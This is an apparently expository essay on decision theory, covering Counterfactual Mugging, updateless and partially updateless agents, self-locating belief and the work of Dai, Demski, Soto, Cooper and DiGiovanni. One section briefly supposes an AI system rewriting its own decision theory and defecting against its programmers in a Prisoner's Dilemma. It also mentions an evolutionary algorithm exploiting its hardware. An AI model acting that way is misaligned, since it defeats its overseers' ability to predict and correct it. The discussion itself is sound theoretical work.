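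In Counterfactual Mugging, the agent decides whether to pay only after seeing tails, when it no longer gives any weight to the $10,000 it could have received on heads. Before learning the result, the agent therefore has the same kind of reason to resist updating as a realistic agent has to resist a change of goals. This is why an EDT agent would pay not to hear the result. Parfit's Hitchhiker is similar. Once in town, the traveller gives no weight to being left in the desert, even though the point of being willing to pay is to make that less likely.

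Soto's comparison therefore matters in practice only when one of the two conditions for harmless updating fails, so that the policy affects either the odds of an observation or the payoff in another branch. When both conditions hold, the weights shift just as much, but the agent has no reason to object. Impatience can cause a conflict even when both hold. The agent with the $190 ends up disagreeing with its earlier self, although there is no predictor and its actions affect no other branch.

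A predictor can also give an agent a reason to welcome a change of goals. Before Omega's scan, an agent might give itself a desire to pay when Omega asks, strong enough to outweigh the loss of $100. This change would be worth $4,950 by the agent's old goals. The theorem for realistic agents excludes such cases, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's self-modifications can affect its observations only through its later actions. Omega breaks that assumption by responding to the modification itself.

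### Probabilities as degrees of caring

So far, the weights on heads and tails have been beliefs, and the talk of caring has been a comparison. Dai takes it literally in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). He considers four things that the weights on possible worlds might be:

- beliefs about which world is the only real one
- beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in
- measures of how real each world is
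- measures of how much one cares about each world, all of them being real

Under each interpretation, the choice of weights is somewhat arbitrary. Before any observation, the weights are supposed to express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. For example, a prior that favours worlds with short programs depends on the programming language, and the agent has no evidence yet about which language to use. Dai leans toward the fourth interpretation because arbitrariness is less of a problem for values than for beliefs. He acknowledges that this interpretation adds another hard problem about values, which may never be solved.

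Scott Garrabrant holds the same view. In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, he says that a coin's having a 90% chance of heads means that he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails.

If the weights are degrees of caring, an agent that updates from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1) has changed its values. An agent that protects its values would keep the original weights and pay Omega. Dai therefore regards ordinary updating as an approximation to UDT that works in most situations.

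Readers objected that this makes the difference between a creationist and an atheist a matter of taste. One asked why he shouldn't give all his weight to worlds where things turn out as he wishes. Dai answered that people don't care only about such worlds, just as they don't rewrite their utility functions to make everything infinitely good. He asked whether the reader would start putting his money into lottery tickets if he became convinced that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, the reader already cared more about simple worlds. A commenter on *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* similarly asked whether caring only about universes where God exists amounts to being certain that God exists.

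Dai's answer explains why people don't indulge in wishful thinking, but it relies on the values they happen to have, so it gives no reason to criticise somebody whose values ignored the unwelcome worlds. For the same reason, the caring interpretation can't show on its own that one ought to pay Omega. If the weights are a matter of value, an agent may value the branches equally or value only the one it finds itself in.

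Interpreting probabilities as degrees of caring has a more conventional use in the philosophy of quantum mechanics. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Hilary Greaves argues that someone who accepts the many-worlds interpretation can't be uncertain which result a measurement will have, since every result will occur. Such a person should care about all her future branches, and the probabilities can be how much she cares about each. Greaves's branches are all real and in the future, whereas the agent facing Omega would have to care about a branch that didn't happen, since Nesov's postscript rules out many worlds as a reason to pay.

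Those who reject the caring view usually want an objective measure over possible worlds. According to *PSA*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber take this position, while Dai, Garrabrant and Paul Christiano favour a "caring measure". An objective measure based on simplicity has its own odd consequences, such as making people matter more the easier they are to locate in the universe. Matolcsi seeks a middle way in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. He gives each distribution of worlds a fixed weight according to how much he cares about it, so learning that space holds a hundred times as many stars as he had thought doesn't make that distribution matter more.

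### Caring only about the actual world

A 2019 discussion on LessWrong considered the agent that refuses to pay. The person who started it leaned toward paying but wanted a justification. He argued that if some agent could enjoy being hit on the head with a hammer, another could surely be indifferent to versions of itself in branches that never happened. Some people would find its values odd, but he saw no inconsistency in them.

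An agent whose goal is "money in the actual world" may well have coherent values, but it is still dynamically inconsistent. Before the toss, it doesn't know which branch will be actual, so it averages over both and approves of paying, as an EDT agent does. It later refuses to pay, even though the description of its goal hasn't changed.

A commenter offered a symmetric version of the case to show what such an agent loses. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

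| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse either way | $0 | $0 |

An agent that ignores the other branch when it chooses will refuse whether the coin lands heads or tails and get nothing, while one that cares about both branches gets $9,900 either way. Someone objected that EDT might recommend paying here even after the agent has seen the coin, since its answers on heads and on tails may be strongly correlated. The response was that the agent observes different things in the two branches, so its answers need not be correlated.

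The person who opened the discussion found the symmetric case persuasive, and thought that caring about other branches only in cases like this one would be "an unprincipled fudge". But the symmetric case is weaker evidence about the original offer than it looks. In the symmetric case, a policy of paying either way leaves the agent better off in the actual world however the coin lands, so even an agent that cares only about the actual world has a reason to want that policy. In the original case, paying leaves the agent poorer if the coin lands tails.

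The same commenter tried to close this gap with a side bet. Suppose both agents can bet at even odds on Omega's coin before the toss. If the refusing agent bets X dollars on heads, it ends up with X on heads and −X on tails. The paying agent can bet X − 5,050 dollars on heads, where a negative amount means a bet on tails. It ends up with 4,950 + X on heads and 4,950 − X on tails, which is $4,950 more than the refusing agent whichever way the coin lands. However, the side bet requires advance notice of the offer, which Nesov's agent lacks, and an agent with notice could commit to paying.

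### Values tied to one's own position

Most people care more about themselves than about others, which makes it natural to ask whether such self-concern shifts with what a person observes. Philosophers call values indexical when their content depends on who or where the person holding them is. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

1. Its utility function depends on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent.
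2. Its utility function never changes, and contains a detailed description of the individual it favours.
3. It begins by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

An agent with the third design works the way Soto's comparison describes. When it sees tails, it stops caring about the version of itself that would have seen heads, so it refuses to pay. Dai says that the first design refuses too, though commenters disputed whether Omega's offer can be explained to AIXI. The second design doesn't fit humans, who aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

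In the comments, Dai gives a simpler case with no coin or predictor. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units. Once the copy knows which one it is, it takes the one unit for itself. Both copies exist, so learning this rules out no possible world but changes whom the agent cares about. The example still fits the rule about when the change does harm, because one copy's action determines what the other receives.

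Dai expects that an AI of the third kind that notices this conflict in itself would freeze its values, copying its current ones into a utility function that no longer changes. A human might instead decide that the earlier changes were mistakes and undo them, but someone who undoes every change back to the first observation is no longer selfish. Dai's remaining option is to keep the inconsistent decision theory, perhaps because one values having a theory that isn't too alien. Freezing after seeing tails comes too late for Omega's present offer, since the frozen values already give no weight to the heads outcome.

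An agent's concern for other branches could also shrink without disappearing. Suppose that after seeing tails, the agent values a dollar on heads at a fraction k of a dollar on tails. With a perfect predictor, it pays the $100 if k × $10,000 exceeds $100, so any k above 1% is enough. If the prize were only $101, k would have to exceed 99%. For any k below one, the earlier and later selves still disagree about some offers. With k at 10%, for example, the agent refuses to pay when the prize is between $100 and $1,000, though before the toss it would have approved of paying.

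Commenting on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai allowed that updating may be philosophically correct for people with indexical values, but he was unsure whether it is correct to have such values.

### The coin as a moral question

Abram Demski, who favours paying, has proposed a way to make refusal legitimate too. He treats the result of the toss as part of the agent's moral uncertainty, meaning its uncertainty about what it ought to value. One can model this with a single utility function that assigns the same thing different values in different possible worlds. In the example on LessWrong's page *Moral uncertainty*, eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if he didn't. An agent with this utility function has a reason to study history to find out how much cake is worth.

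Demski had used the same device in *Geometric UDT*, where an AI system is uncertain whether humans value puppies or rainbows. Each possibility has probability one half, and the system will learn which is true soon after it is switched on. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. In one version, the correct values concern only what happens in the actual universe. In the other, which Demski calls "nosy", they give equal weight to what the system would have done in the other universe.

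| Policy | Expected value, ordinary values | Expected value, nosy values |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

With ordinary values, UDT and an updating agent both make whatever humans turn out to value. But if the values are nosy, meaning that the payoff in one branch depends on an action in another, UDT makes rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies. This dependence comes from the values themselves and doesn't require a predictor.

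One reader thought that always making rainbows was the right answer, since by assumption neither set of values gives special weight to the actual universe. Demski replied that the probabilities stand for uncertainty about what humans value, and that making rainbows would be a disaster if humans truly value puppies. His solution treats the possible values as parties to a bargain. The agent starts from what an updateful agent would do and departs from it only if every party gains. Among such departures, it picks the one with the highest product of gains.

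For Omega's coin, one party would care only about money on heads and the other only about money on tails. Paying gives the first party $10,000 and costs the second $100, while refusing gives both nothing. Neither policy is better for both parties, so a rule that forbids only policies that are worse for everyone permits either. If bargaining starts from refusal, the tails party has no reason to agree to pay, so the agent refuses. In the symmetric version, a policy of paying whichever way the coin lands gives each party $9,900, so the agent pays. An agent can therefore refuse the original offer and accept the symmetric one on the same principle, which answers the complaint that treating them differently is a fudge.

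Demski extends this to a range of theories. At one end, every fact counts as part of the moral uncertainty, and the agent may behave as if it updated on everything. At the other, no fact does, so there is only one party and the agent follows ordinary UDT. The agent's decisions are united by the moral question they all concern, even when they rest on different beliefs about the answer. He presents the idea as unfinished and is unsure of the details.

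The proposal makes it easy to excuse a refusal to pay. The value of making puppies plausibly depends on what humans want, but a coin toss gives no reason to think that a dollar matters only if the coin lands tails. Without some limit on which facts count as moral, an agent could defend almost any reversal by saying it had learned something about its values.

The bargaining version does not remove the inconsistency either. If a contract to pay is offered before the scan, an updateful EDT agent signs it, so bargaining starts from signing. The agent still signs under bargaining, because declining would cost the heads party $10,000. Without a contract, the same agent refuses to pay after tails.

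## How an agent that updates can still come to pay

An updating agent refuses to pay Omega because, once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. A contract can change that by making refusal cost more than paying. An agent that can rewrite itself can change its decision rule. And an agent that isn't sure the coin landed tails may have to include the $10,000 in its calculation again.

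### Commitments that somebody else enforces

Under Nesov's contract, the agent forfeits $1,000 to a third party if it refuses to pay Omega. Any penalty above $100 would be enough to make it pay. An agent that pays Omega never owes the penalty, so a larger penalty costs it nothing.

A CDT agent will sign the contract only before the scan, and an EDT agent only before it sees tails. The third party must also be willing to enforce the contract. After tails, the agent would give up to $100 to be let off. The third party gets nothing if the agent pays Omega, so both gain if the agent pays the third party, say, $50 to tear up the contract. A perfect Omega would foresee this deal and pay nothing on heads. The agent would be safer leaving the $1,000 as a deposit with a machine that can't renegotiate.

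The agent must also have foreseen the offer. If it thinks Omega will turn up with probability e, the contract is worth e × $4,950, so at a fee of $5 it should sign if e is above about 0.1%. Nesov's agent has no advance notice, so it never makes this calculation.

A contract also covers only the offers it describes. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader, who expected to meet neither Omega nor its rival No-mega, declined to commit either way. Nesov replied that one should commit to paying in exactly the situation he had described, not to paying anyone who asks. He added that one could also generalise and make each decision on the spot in a way one's earlier self would endorse. An outsider would find such general terms hard to enforce, because they would have to work out what the agent would have wanted. An agent that can edit its own decision procedure could write the general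 rule into itself.

### An agent that rewrites itself on Monday

Suppose on Monday a CDT agent can write the program that will make all its later choices. It may meet either of two Omegas, both perfect predictors, and it hasn't seen how either Omega's coin lands. One Omega will scan the agent on Tuesday. The other scanned it on Sunday and worked out what program it would write and what that program would do.

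As with the contract, under CDT paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing if the scan is still to come, and $50 less if it has already happened. The agent therefore writes a program that pays an Omega that scans on Tuesday but refuses one that scanned on Sunday. A program that always pays would be simpler, but under CDT the exception saves $50 on average. The Omega that scanned on Sunday foresaw the exception, so the agent gets nothing from it if the coin lands heads.

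Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes how such a program handles Newcomb's problem. It takes one box if the predictor examined the program itself, and both boxes if the predictor examined the CDT agent that wrote it. The program acts as if it controls things correlated with its choices, but only those causally downstream of its own creation. Arbital ascribes "magical significance" to that moment. Any programs it writes will keep the same cutoff. If the Monday program moved the cutoff to Wednesday, its successor would refuse to pay an Omega that had scanned on Tuesday, and by the Monday program's standards that would waste $4,950.

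An EDT agent writes a different program. The agent's decision to become a payer is evidence that the Sunday scan showed an agent about to become one. If that evidence is conclusive, paying is worth $4,950 with either Omega, so the program pays both. If the agent already knew on Monday that the coin had landed tails, however, it would write a program that refuses, because it would already have ruled out the prize. The EDT agent's program uses Monday's probabilities as its prior and ignores only information that arrives later.

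| Situation on Monday | Program written by a CDT agent | Program written by an EDT agent | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin unseen, scan due on Tuesday | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Coin unseen, scan made on Sunday | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Coin known to have landed tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The last column assumes that the UDT agent's prior does not include the coin's result, and that the agent takes into account evidential or logical links between its choice and the prediction. Neither updating agent has a reason to turn itself into a UDT agent. The CDT agent sees no benefit in acting on a correlation that predates the program, and the EDT agent sees no benefit in a branch it has already ruled out.

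An EDT agent may gain a lot by rewriting itself in time. In the Evidential Blackmail problem, devised by Soares and Fallenstein, a trading system assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the system perfectly. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. The message explains all this. Once an EDT system has read it, paying is proof that there is no scandal and refusing is proof that there is one. It prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays.

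Before any message arrives, the expected losses look very different:

- a system that would pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- a system that would refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

An EDT system would therefore spend up to $99.6 million for the chance to be rewritten beforehand to refuse. A CDT system already refuses, since paying can't prevent a scandal.

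### Which Monday?

Wei Dai raised a difficulty about the timing of the rewrite in a 2024 exchange in the comments on Anthony DiGiovanni's post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. Dai first noted, as a reason to prefer a rewrite to a fixed plan, that the later self may have more computing power and be better placed to find the right choice. DiGiovanni agreed that an agent should make itself updateless, but only with respect to the prior it holds when it does so.

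Dai then imagined somebody who isn't yet convinced, but who resolves that if he ever becomes updateless, he will use today's prior instead of the one he holds by then. Dai saw nothing to stop this person from later reasoning that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea. He could then treat his failure to make it as an accident, and correct it by acting as if he had.

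DiGiovanni replied that from his present perspective there is no mistake to correct. A hypothetical predecessor might have wanted to bind him, but none did. This seems right as an account of what EDT recommends. An EDT agent looks for the best program by its current probabilities, which give it no reason to go back to earlier ones. Anyone who wants to use the fifteen-year-old's prior needs a reason from outside EDT.

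### Why this might matter to AI designers

An AI system that follows CDT or EDT and expects to deal with predictors has an incentive to replace its own decision theory. Even designers who studied the original carefully may not know what the replacement will be, and a rewrite can introduce new errors. The replacement also keeps some of the original's weaknesses. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. Suppose the programmers cooperate if and only if they expect the system to, and the payoffs are as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. Then cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the system, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. But if the programmers formed their expectations before the system could rewrite itself,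 a CDT system would write a program that defects.

The designers are in a better position, because they choose before anybody can inspect the system. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that will play against an exact copy of itself. Someone who can change the agent's code only after it has been copied should make it defect, as CDT implies, but someone writing the algorithm that both will run should make it cooperate. Even a designer who accepts CDT can therefore have a causal reason not to install it.

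They also argue that testing is no substitute for a theory of good decisions, because a capable system may meet situations its programmers never imagined. In their example, an evolutionary algorithm that had to produce an oscillating circuit turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have done this in a simulation of the board alone. How much this matters depends on how often AI systems will face others who can predict them. Such encounters are more plausible for software, because a program is easier to inspect or copy than a person.

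### Perhaps the agent is the simulation

Nesov's agent has had no chance to sign anything or rewrite itself, but it may still have a reason to pay if Omega predicts by simulation. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent in detail, tells the simulated agent that the coin landed tails, and watches whether it pays. An agent that hears "tails" then can't conclude that the coin landed tails, because it may be the simulation. In that case, the coin landed heads and its answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000.

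If the agent gives each possibility a credence (a degree of belief) of one half, paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

If the agent's credence that it is the simulation is one half, paying has the same expected value as it did before the toss, even though the agent has updated on everything it has observed. The possible gain and the possible loss are both ordinary causal effects of paying, so CDT recommends it. Paying is better than refusing at any credence above 100/10,100, just under 1%.

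The calculation favors paying only if the simulated agent wants the real one to have the money. If it cares only about what happens to itself, the $10,000 gives it no reason to pay. One can reply that self-interest includes caring about anyone with the same memories and character, including the person outside the simulation. But that is a claim about what the agent values, and an agent could reject it without being wrong about the coin.

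The argument also assumes that Omega makes its prediction by simulating an agent with the same point of view as the real one. If Omega predicts from DNA or a questionnaire instead, no simulated agent hears "tails", and an agent that knows this can be sure it is real. Omega must also lie to the simulated agent by announcing tails when the coin landed heads. If it never did, an agent that heard "tails" would know it was real and would refuse to pay.

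Cooper and colleagues consider extending the argument to predictors that don't simulate anyone. Perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves. An agent that believes a prediction will match its action exactly might then treat the prediction as a copy of itself. The argument would apply more widely, but the agent would have to take seriously the possibility that it is a calculation the predictor is making.

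### How much credence to give each possibility

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about which of several people one is, or which of several moments it is now. Philosophers disagree about how to form them, and the standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. On heads they wake her once. On tails they wake her twice, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. Halfers say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, since she always knew she would wake up. Thirders say 1/3, since over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

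Cooper and colleagues show how the same dispute arises for a predictor in Newcomb's problem that is right 75% of the time. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills or leaves the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. A thirder gives credence 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer gives 1/4. A CDT agent takes one box in either case:

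- thirder: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667 better than taking both
- halfer: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250 better

In general, thirders give each situation a credence proportional to how many times, on average, the agent or a copy will be in it. Cooper and colleagues call this rule Generalised Thirding.

### When CDT permits the prior-optimal policy

Cooper and colleagues mainly ask whether CDT can always reach the prior-optimal policy, given suitable self-locating beliefs. They let the agent randomise, so a policy π is a set of probabilities for its actions. They use the term "dependants" for other parts of the world that may respond to that policy, such as a predictor, a twin or a copy. Each dependant has a dependence function F, which turns the agent's policy into the dependant's own probabilities, F(π). For an exact copy, F(π) = π. If the agent takes one box with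 probability p, the 75% predictor fills the box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p.

The problem then runs through a series of states. In each one, a dependant draws an action from its probabilities, independently of earlier draws. The final state determines the agent's utility. The policy's value under the prior, V(π), is the expected utility over all possible runs.

CDT evaluates one action at a time. Given its beliefs about which dependant it might be, the agent considers what would happen if it took a particular action now and π determined the actions everywhere else. CDT permits π if an agent that expects to follow π finds no action better than the ones π uses.

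Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proved in 1997 that, when every dependant is an exact copy, CDT with Generalised Thirding permits every prior-optimal policy. Oesterheld and Conitzer later identified all the policies it permits. They are the ones for which

∂V/∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every action a,

where the derivative is the rate at which V changes as the policy shifts toward a. In other words, no small change in the policy would start to improve it. With one simulation on heads, an agent that pays Omega with probability p has V(p) = $4,950p. This rises all the way to p = 1, so CDT permits only certain payment.

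Cooper and colleagues extend the result to dependants that aren't copies:

- *Exact simulation.* Some dependence functions are equivalent to sampling the agent's action a fixed number of times and applying a rule to the results. This is possible exactly when F is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. CDT then permits every prior-optimal policy.
- *Approximate simulation.* If F is continuous, so that tiny changes in the policy never make it jump, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. As the approximation improves, some sequence of policies that CDT permits converges on the prior-optimal ones.
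- *Local simulation.* If F is differentiable, so that it has a well-defined slope everywhere, the simulations need only reproduce the effect of small changes around the policy the agent expects to follow. CDT again permits every prior-optimal policy.

For differentiable functions, they also offer Generalised Generalised Thirding, a rule that needs no simulations. It weights the credence in being a given dependant according to how strongly that dependant responds to the agent's policy.

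A decision theory that permits the best policy can also permit bad ones. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who must choose twice, with no memory of the first choice. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives credence 6/7 to being simulated.

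| Policies CDT permits Dorothea | Value by the prior |
|---|---|
| Never cooperate | 2.08 |
| Cooperate with probability of about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| Cooperate with probability of about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy of all, but the middle one is the worst.

CDT can also permit more than one policy in Omega's game. Suppose Omega runs two simulations on heads and gives the prize only if both pay. An agent that pays with probability p then has an expected value of V(p) = $5,000p² − $50p. CDT permits always paying, which is worth $4,950 on average. It also permits refusing, because an agent that expects to refuse also expects the other simulation to refuse, so its own payment would not win the prize. CDT even permits paying with probability 0.005, the worst policy, which loses 12.5 cents on average. To be sure of paying, the agent needs another rule for choosing among the policies CDT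 permits.

### Where the method fails

Continuity matters because of cases like this one, which Cooper and colleagues use in an impossibility proof. A predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it foresees any chance, however small, that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy is certain that the wine is safe. If the agent is the real one, drinking therefore looks better by 1. If it is part of the prediction, its choice makes no difference, since it expects the real agent not to drink.

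CDT therefore doesn't permit the best policy here under any self-locating beliefs that meet two conditions. The agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and treat taking an action in that copy's position as making the copy more likely to take it. The agent must also give no credence to situations that can't arise under the policy. If Omega rewarded only people who were absolutely certain to pay, its dependence function would have a similar jump, so the positive theorems wouldn't guarantee anything about that case.

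The draws must also be independent. Suppose an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box that the simulated agent didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the agent and its simulation can randomise independently, choosing a box at random gains 50 cents on average. If their random choices always match, every box the agent takes is empty, so it does best to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so taking one looks 50 cents better than taking neither. CDT therefore doesn't permit the best policy.

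Even where the theorems apply, they don't explain why an agent would hold the required beliefs. If Omega runs simulations, ordinary reasoning about copies leads to these beliefs. Without simulations, Generalised Generalised Thirding allows infinitely many sets of weights for the same problem, and the evidence doesn't favour one set over another. Cooper and colleagues say explicitly that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. Their results show that paying is compatible with CDT in many cases, but a CDT agent that simply believes it is real will still refuse.

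### How EDT can count its influence twice

EDT can recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem without self-locating beliefs, but it needs self-locating uncertainty to recommend paying after the agent hears "tails". Combining EDT with Generalised Thirding causes a new problem, because the number of copies enters the calculation twice. Thirding already gives more weight to a branch that contains more copies. EDT then treats the agent's choice as evidence of what all those copies do, and counts all the results in the value of that choice.

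Suppose Omega runs two simulations on heads and follows the answer of one of them, picked at random. On average the agent hears "tails" twice as often in a simulation as in reality, so it gives heads a credence of 2/3. With a prize of only $80, the values of paying are:

- by the prior: 0.5 × $80 − 0.5 × $100 = −$10
- CDT: 2/3 × 1/2 × $80 − 1/3 × $100 ≈ −$6.67
- EDT: 2/3 × $80 − 1/3 × $100 = $20

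A simulated CDT agent takes into account the 50% chance that Omega will ignore its answer. An EDT agent expects both simulations to give the same answer, so it counts the full prize and accepts an offer that loses money on average. EDT can also be too reluctant to pay. This happens if Omega runs one simulation whichever way the coin lands, because of the extra copy on tails.

| How Omega simulates | Prize needed, by the prior | CDT with thirding | EDT with thirding |
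|---|---|---|---|
| Once, only on heads | Over $100 | Over $100 | Over $100 |
| Twice, only on heads, following one at random | Over $100 | Over $100 | Over $50 |
| Once, however the coin lands | Over $100 | Over $100 | Over $200 |

At Nesov's stakes the agent pays in every case, so the error would go unnoticed. An EDT agent could avoid it by keeping its probability of heads at one half, which gives a threshold of $100 in all three rows. Copies then count once, through the agent's influence, whereas for a CDT thirder they count once through its beliefs. Armstrong proposes a separate Anthropic Decision Theory for problems about copies. He makes only the practical claim that following it brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

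Double counting can even produce a sure loss. On Sunday, before the Sleeping Beauty experiment, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. It is worth $1.50 on average, so she accepts. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she is a thirder who follows EDT, she reasons that on tails she will accept twice, and values the bet at

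1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × 2 × $6 ≈ $1.67.

She accepts again. On heads she ends up with $17 − $19 = −$2, and on tails with −$14 + $12 = −$2.

### The case for updating anyway

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* denies that this loss shows anything wrong with Beauty's beliefs. If she can commit herself on Sunday, EDT tells her to commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, then by the time she wakes she thinks tails is more likely, and given that belief the second bet is a good one. He sees no reason for her to decide as if it were still Sunday.

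DiGiovanni also objects to choosing beliefs because they lead to good bets. Thirding leads to good bets with CDT and bad ones with EDT, so someone unsure which theory is right would have to adjust their belief about the coin to suit their view of rational choice. They would also have to adjust it to their values, since the double counting arises only if Beauty cares about the winnings of her other awakenings. He calls this "bizarrely ad hoc". A belief about how a coin landed should depend on evidence and on general principles for weighing it.

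Refusing to update can also lead to bad choices, as he shows with an example. Ten people sit in separate cubicles. God picks one at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that, in one version, wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose you have a red jacket, care only about your own money, and keep the probability of heads at one half. The bet then looks worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. But under the prior, a policy of accepting loses 25 cents on average, because you would get the jacket on heads only one time in ten. Updating on the jacket lowers the probability of heads to 1/11 and makes the bet worth about −45 cents, so an agent that updates declines, which is the better policy here.

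This is a strong reply to the claim that EDT agents do best by never updating on their own position. Agents that can't commit still face the sure loss, which DiGiovanni accepts as a consequence of acting on one's current beliefs. He compares this to Counterfactual Mugging, where on his view an agent that can commit in advance should do so and pay, while one "born into" the problem has no such reason to pay. An EDT agent that thinks it may be Omega's simulation can still find paying worthwhile after updating, but once it is sure that the coin landed tails, it keeps its $100.

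## Partial updatelessness: which information to set aside

An agent can update on some facts and not others. When it decides whether to pay Omega, it could set aside how the coin landed and still use everything else it knows. Soto calls such decision theories partially updateless, and he has mapped the options. He defines updating in terms of an agent's choices rather than its probabilities. An agent updates on a fact if some of its choices would have been different had the fact been different.

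### The lattice of commitments

Let S be the set of all the facts an agent might learn. A commitment not to update picks out the members of S that the agent will set aside, so there is one possible commitment for each subset of S. With three facts, p, q and r, there are eight:

| Number of facts set aside | Commitments |
|---|---|
| None | { } |
| One | {p}, {q}, {r} |
| Two | {p, q}, {p, r}, {q, r} |
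| Three | {p, q, r} |

An agent with the commitment { } updates on everything, and one with {p, q, r} updates on nothing. One commitment is more updateful than another if the other sets aside all the same facts and at least one more, so {p} is more updateful than {p, q}. Not every pair can be compared this way. An agent with {p} responds to q and ignores p, while an agent with {q} does the opposite. Counting facts doesn't help either. {r} contains fewer facts than {p, q}, but an agent with {r} ignores r, which an agent with {p, q} uses.

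The eight commitments form a lattice, meaning that any two have a smallest commitment that contains both and a largest commitment contained in both. For {p, q} and {q, r}, these are {p, q, r} and {q}.

If S is infinite, an agent can set aside a finite list of facts and update on the rest, or update on a finite list and set aside the rest. Any other commitment needs a rule, which for a computer means a program that accepts or rejects each fact. An infinite set has uncountably many subsets, but there are only countably many programs, so most commitments in the lattice are ones no agent could adopt.

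A real agent also doesn't know everything in S, because some of the facts have never occurred to it. Soto points out that the agent can still commit to updating only on what a certain program accepts, without knowing how the program will treat every fact. The program might reject any message that contains a particular word, or it might be a copy of the agent's whole reasoning. A copy would assess each fact more intelligently, but it would be harder to predict and would have to process the facts that the agent wanted to keep out of its decisions. Since working out what a program will accept is a kind of learning, the agent must also decide when to stop examining the program and commit.

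Facts can also depend on one another. Suppose p is how one coin landed, q is how another landed, and r is whether they landed the same way. An agent that sets aside p but updates on q and r can work out p, so its commitment achieves nothing unless it also sets aside r.

### An example with two bits

Let p be how Omega's coin landed, and let q be how a second fair coin landed. Somebody shows the agent both coins. Omega makes its usual offer, and a quiz host pays $1,000 for correctly naming the side that the second coin shows. Omega predicts perfectly and knows what the agent has committed to set aside. By the prior, the four possible commitments are worth:

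| Facts set aside | From Omega | From the host | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | $4,950 | $1,000 | $5,950 |
| p and q | $4,950 | $500 | $5,450 |
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| q | $0 | $500 | $500 |

An agent that sets aside p pays Omega. An agent that sets aside q has to guess the second coin and is right half the time. The best commitment is to set aside p but not q, which lies in the middle of the lattice. Setting aside p gains $4,950 on average, while setting aside q loses $500.

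An agent that follows UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy using the prior, and it also gets $5,950. Its policy is to pay Omega if asked and to tell the host which side the second coin shows. It never changes the weights it gives to the branches, but by Soto's definition it updates on q, because its answer depends on q. An agent in the bottom row of the lattice, which sets everything aside, is therefore not following UDT. One reader asked Soto whether total updatelessness would mean always taking the same action, and by his definition it would.

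UDT can also draw distinctions that the lattice can't, because a list of facts to set aside applies to every choice alike. Suppose the host asks how Omega's coin landed, rather than the second coin. An agent that updates on p refuses Omega and answers the host correctly, for a total of $1,000. One that sets p aside pays Omega and has to guess the host's answer, for $5,450. A UDT agent gets $5,950 again, because its policy can use p to answer the host and ignore it when answering Omega.

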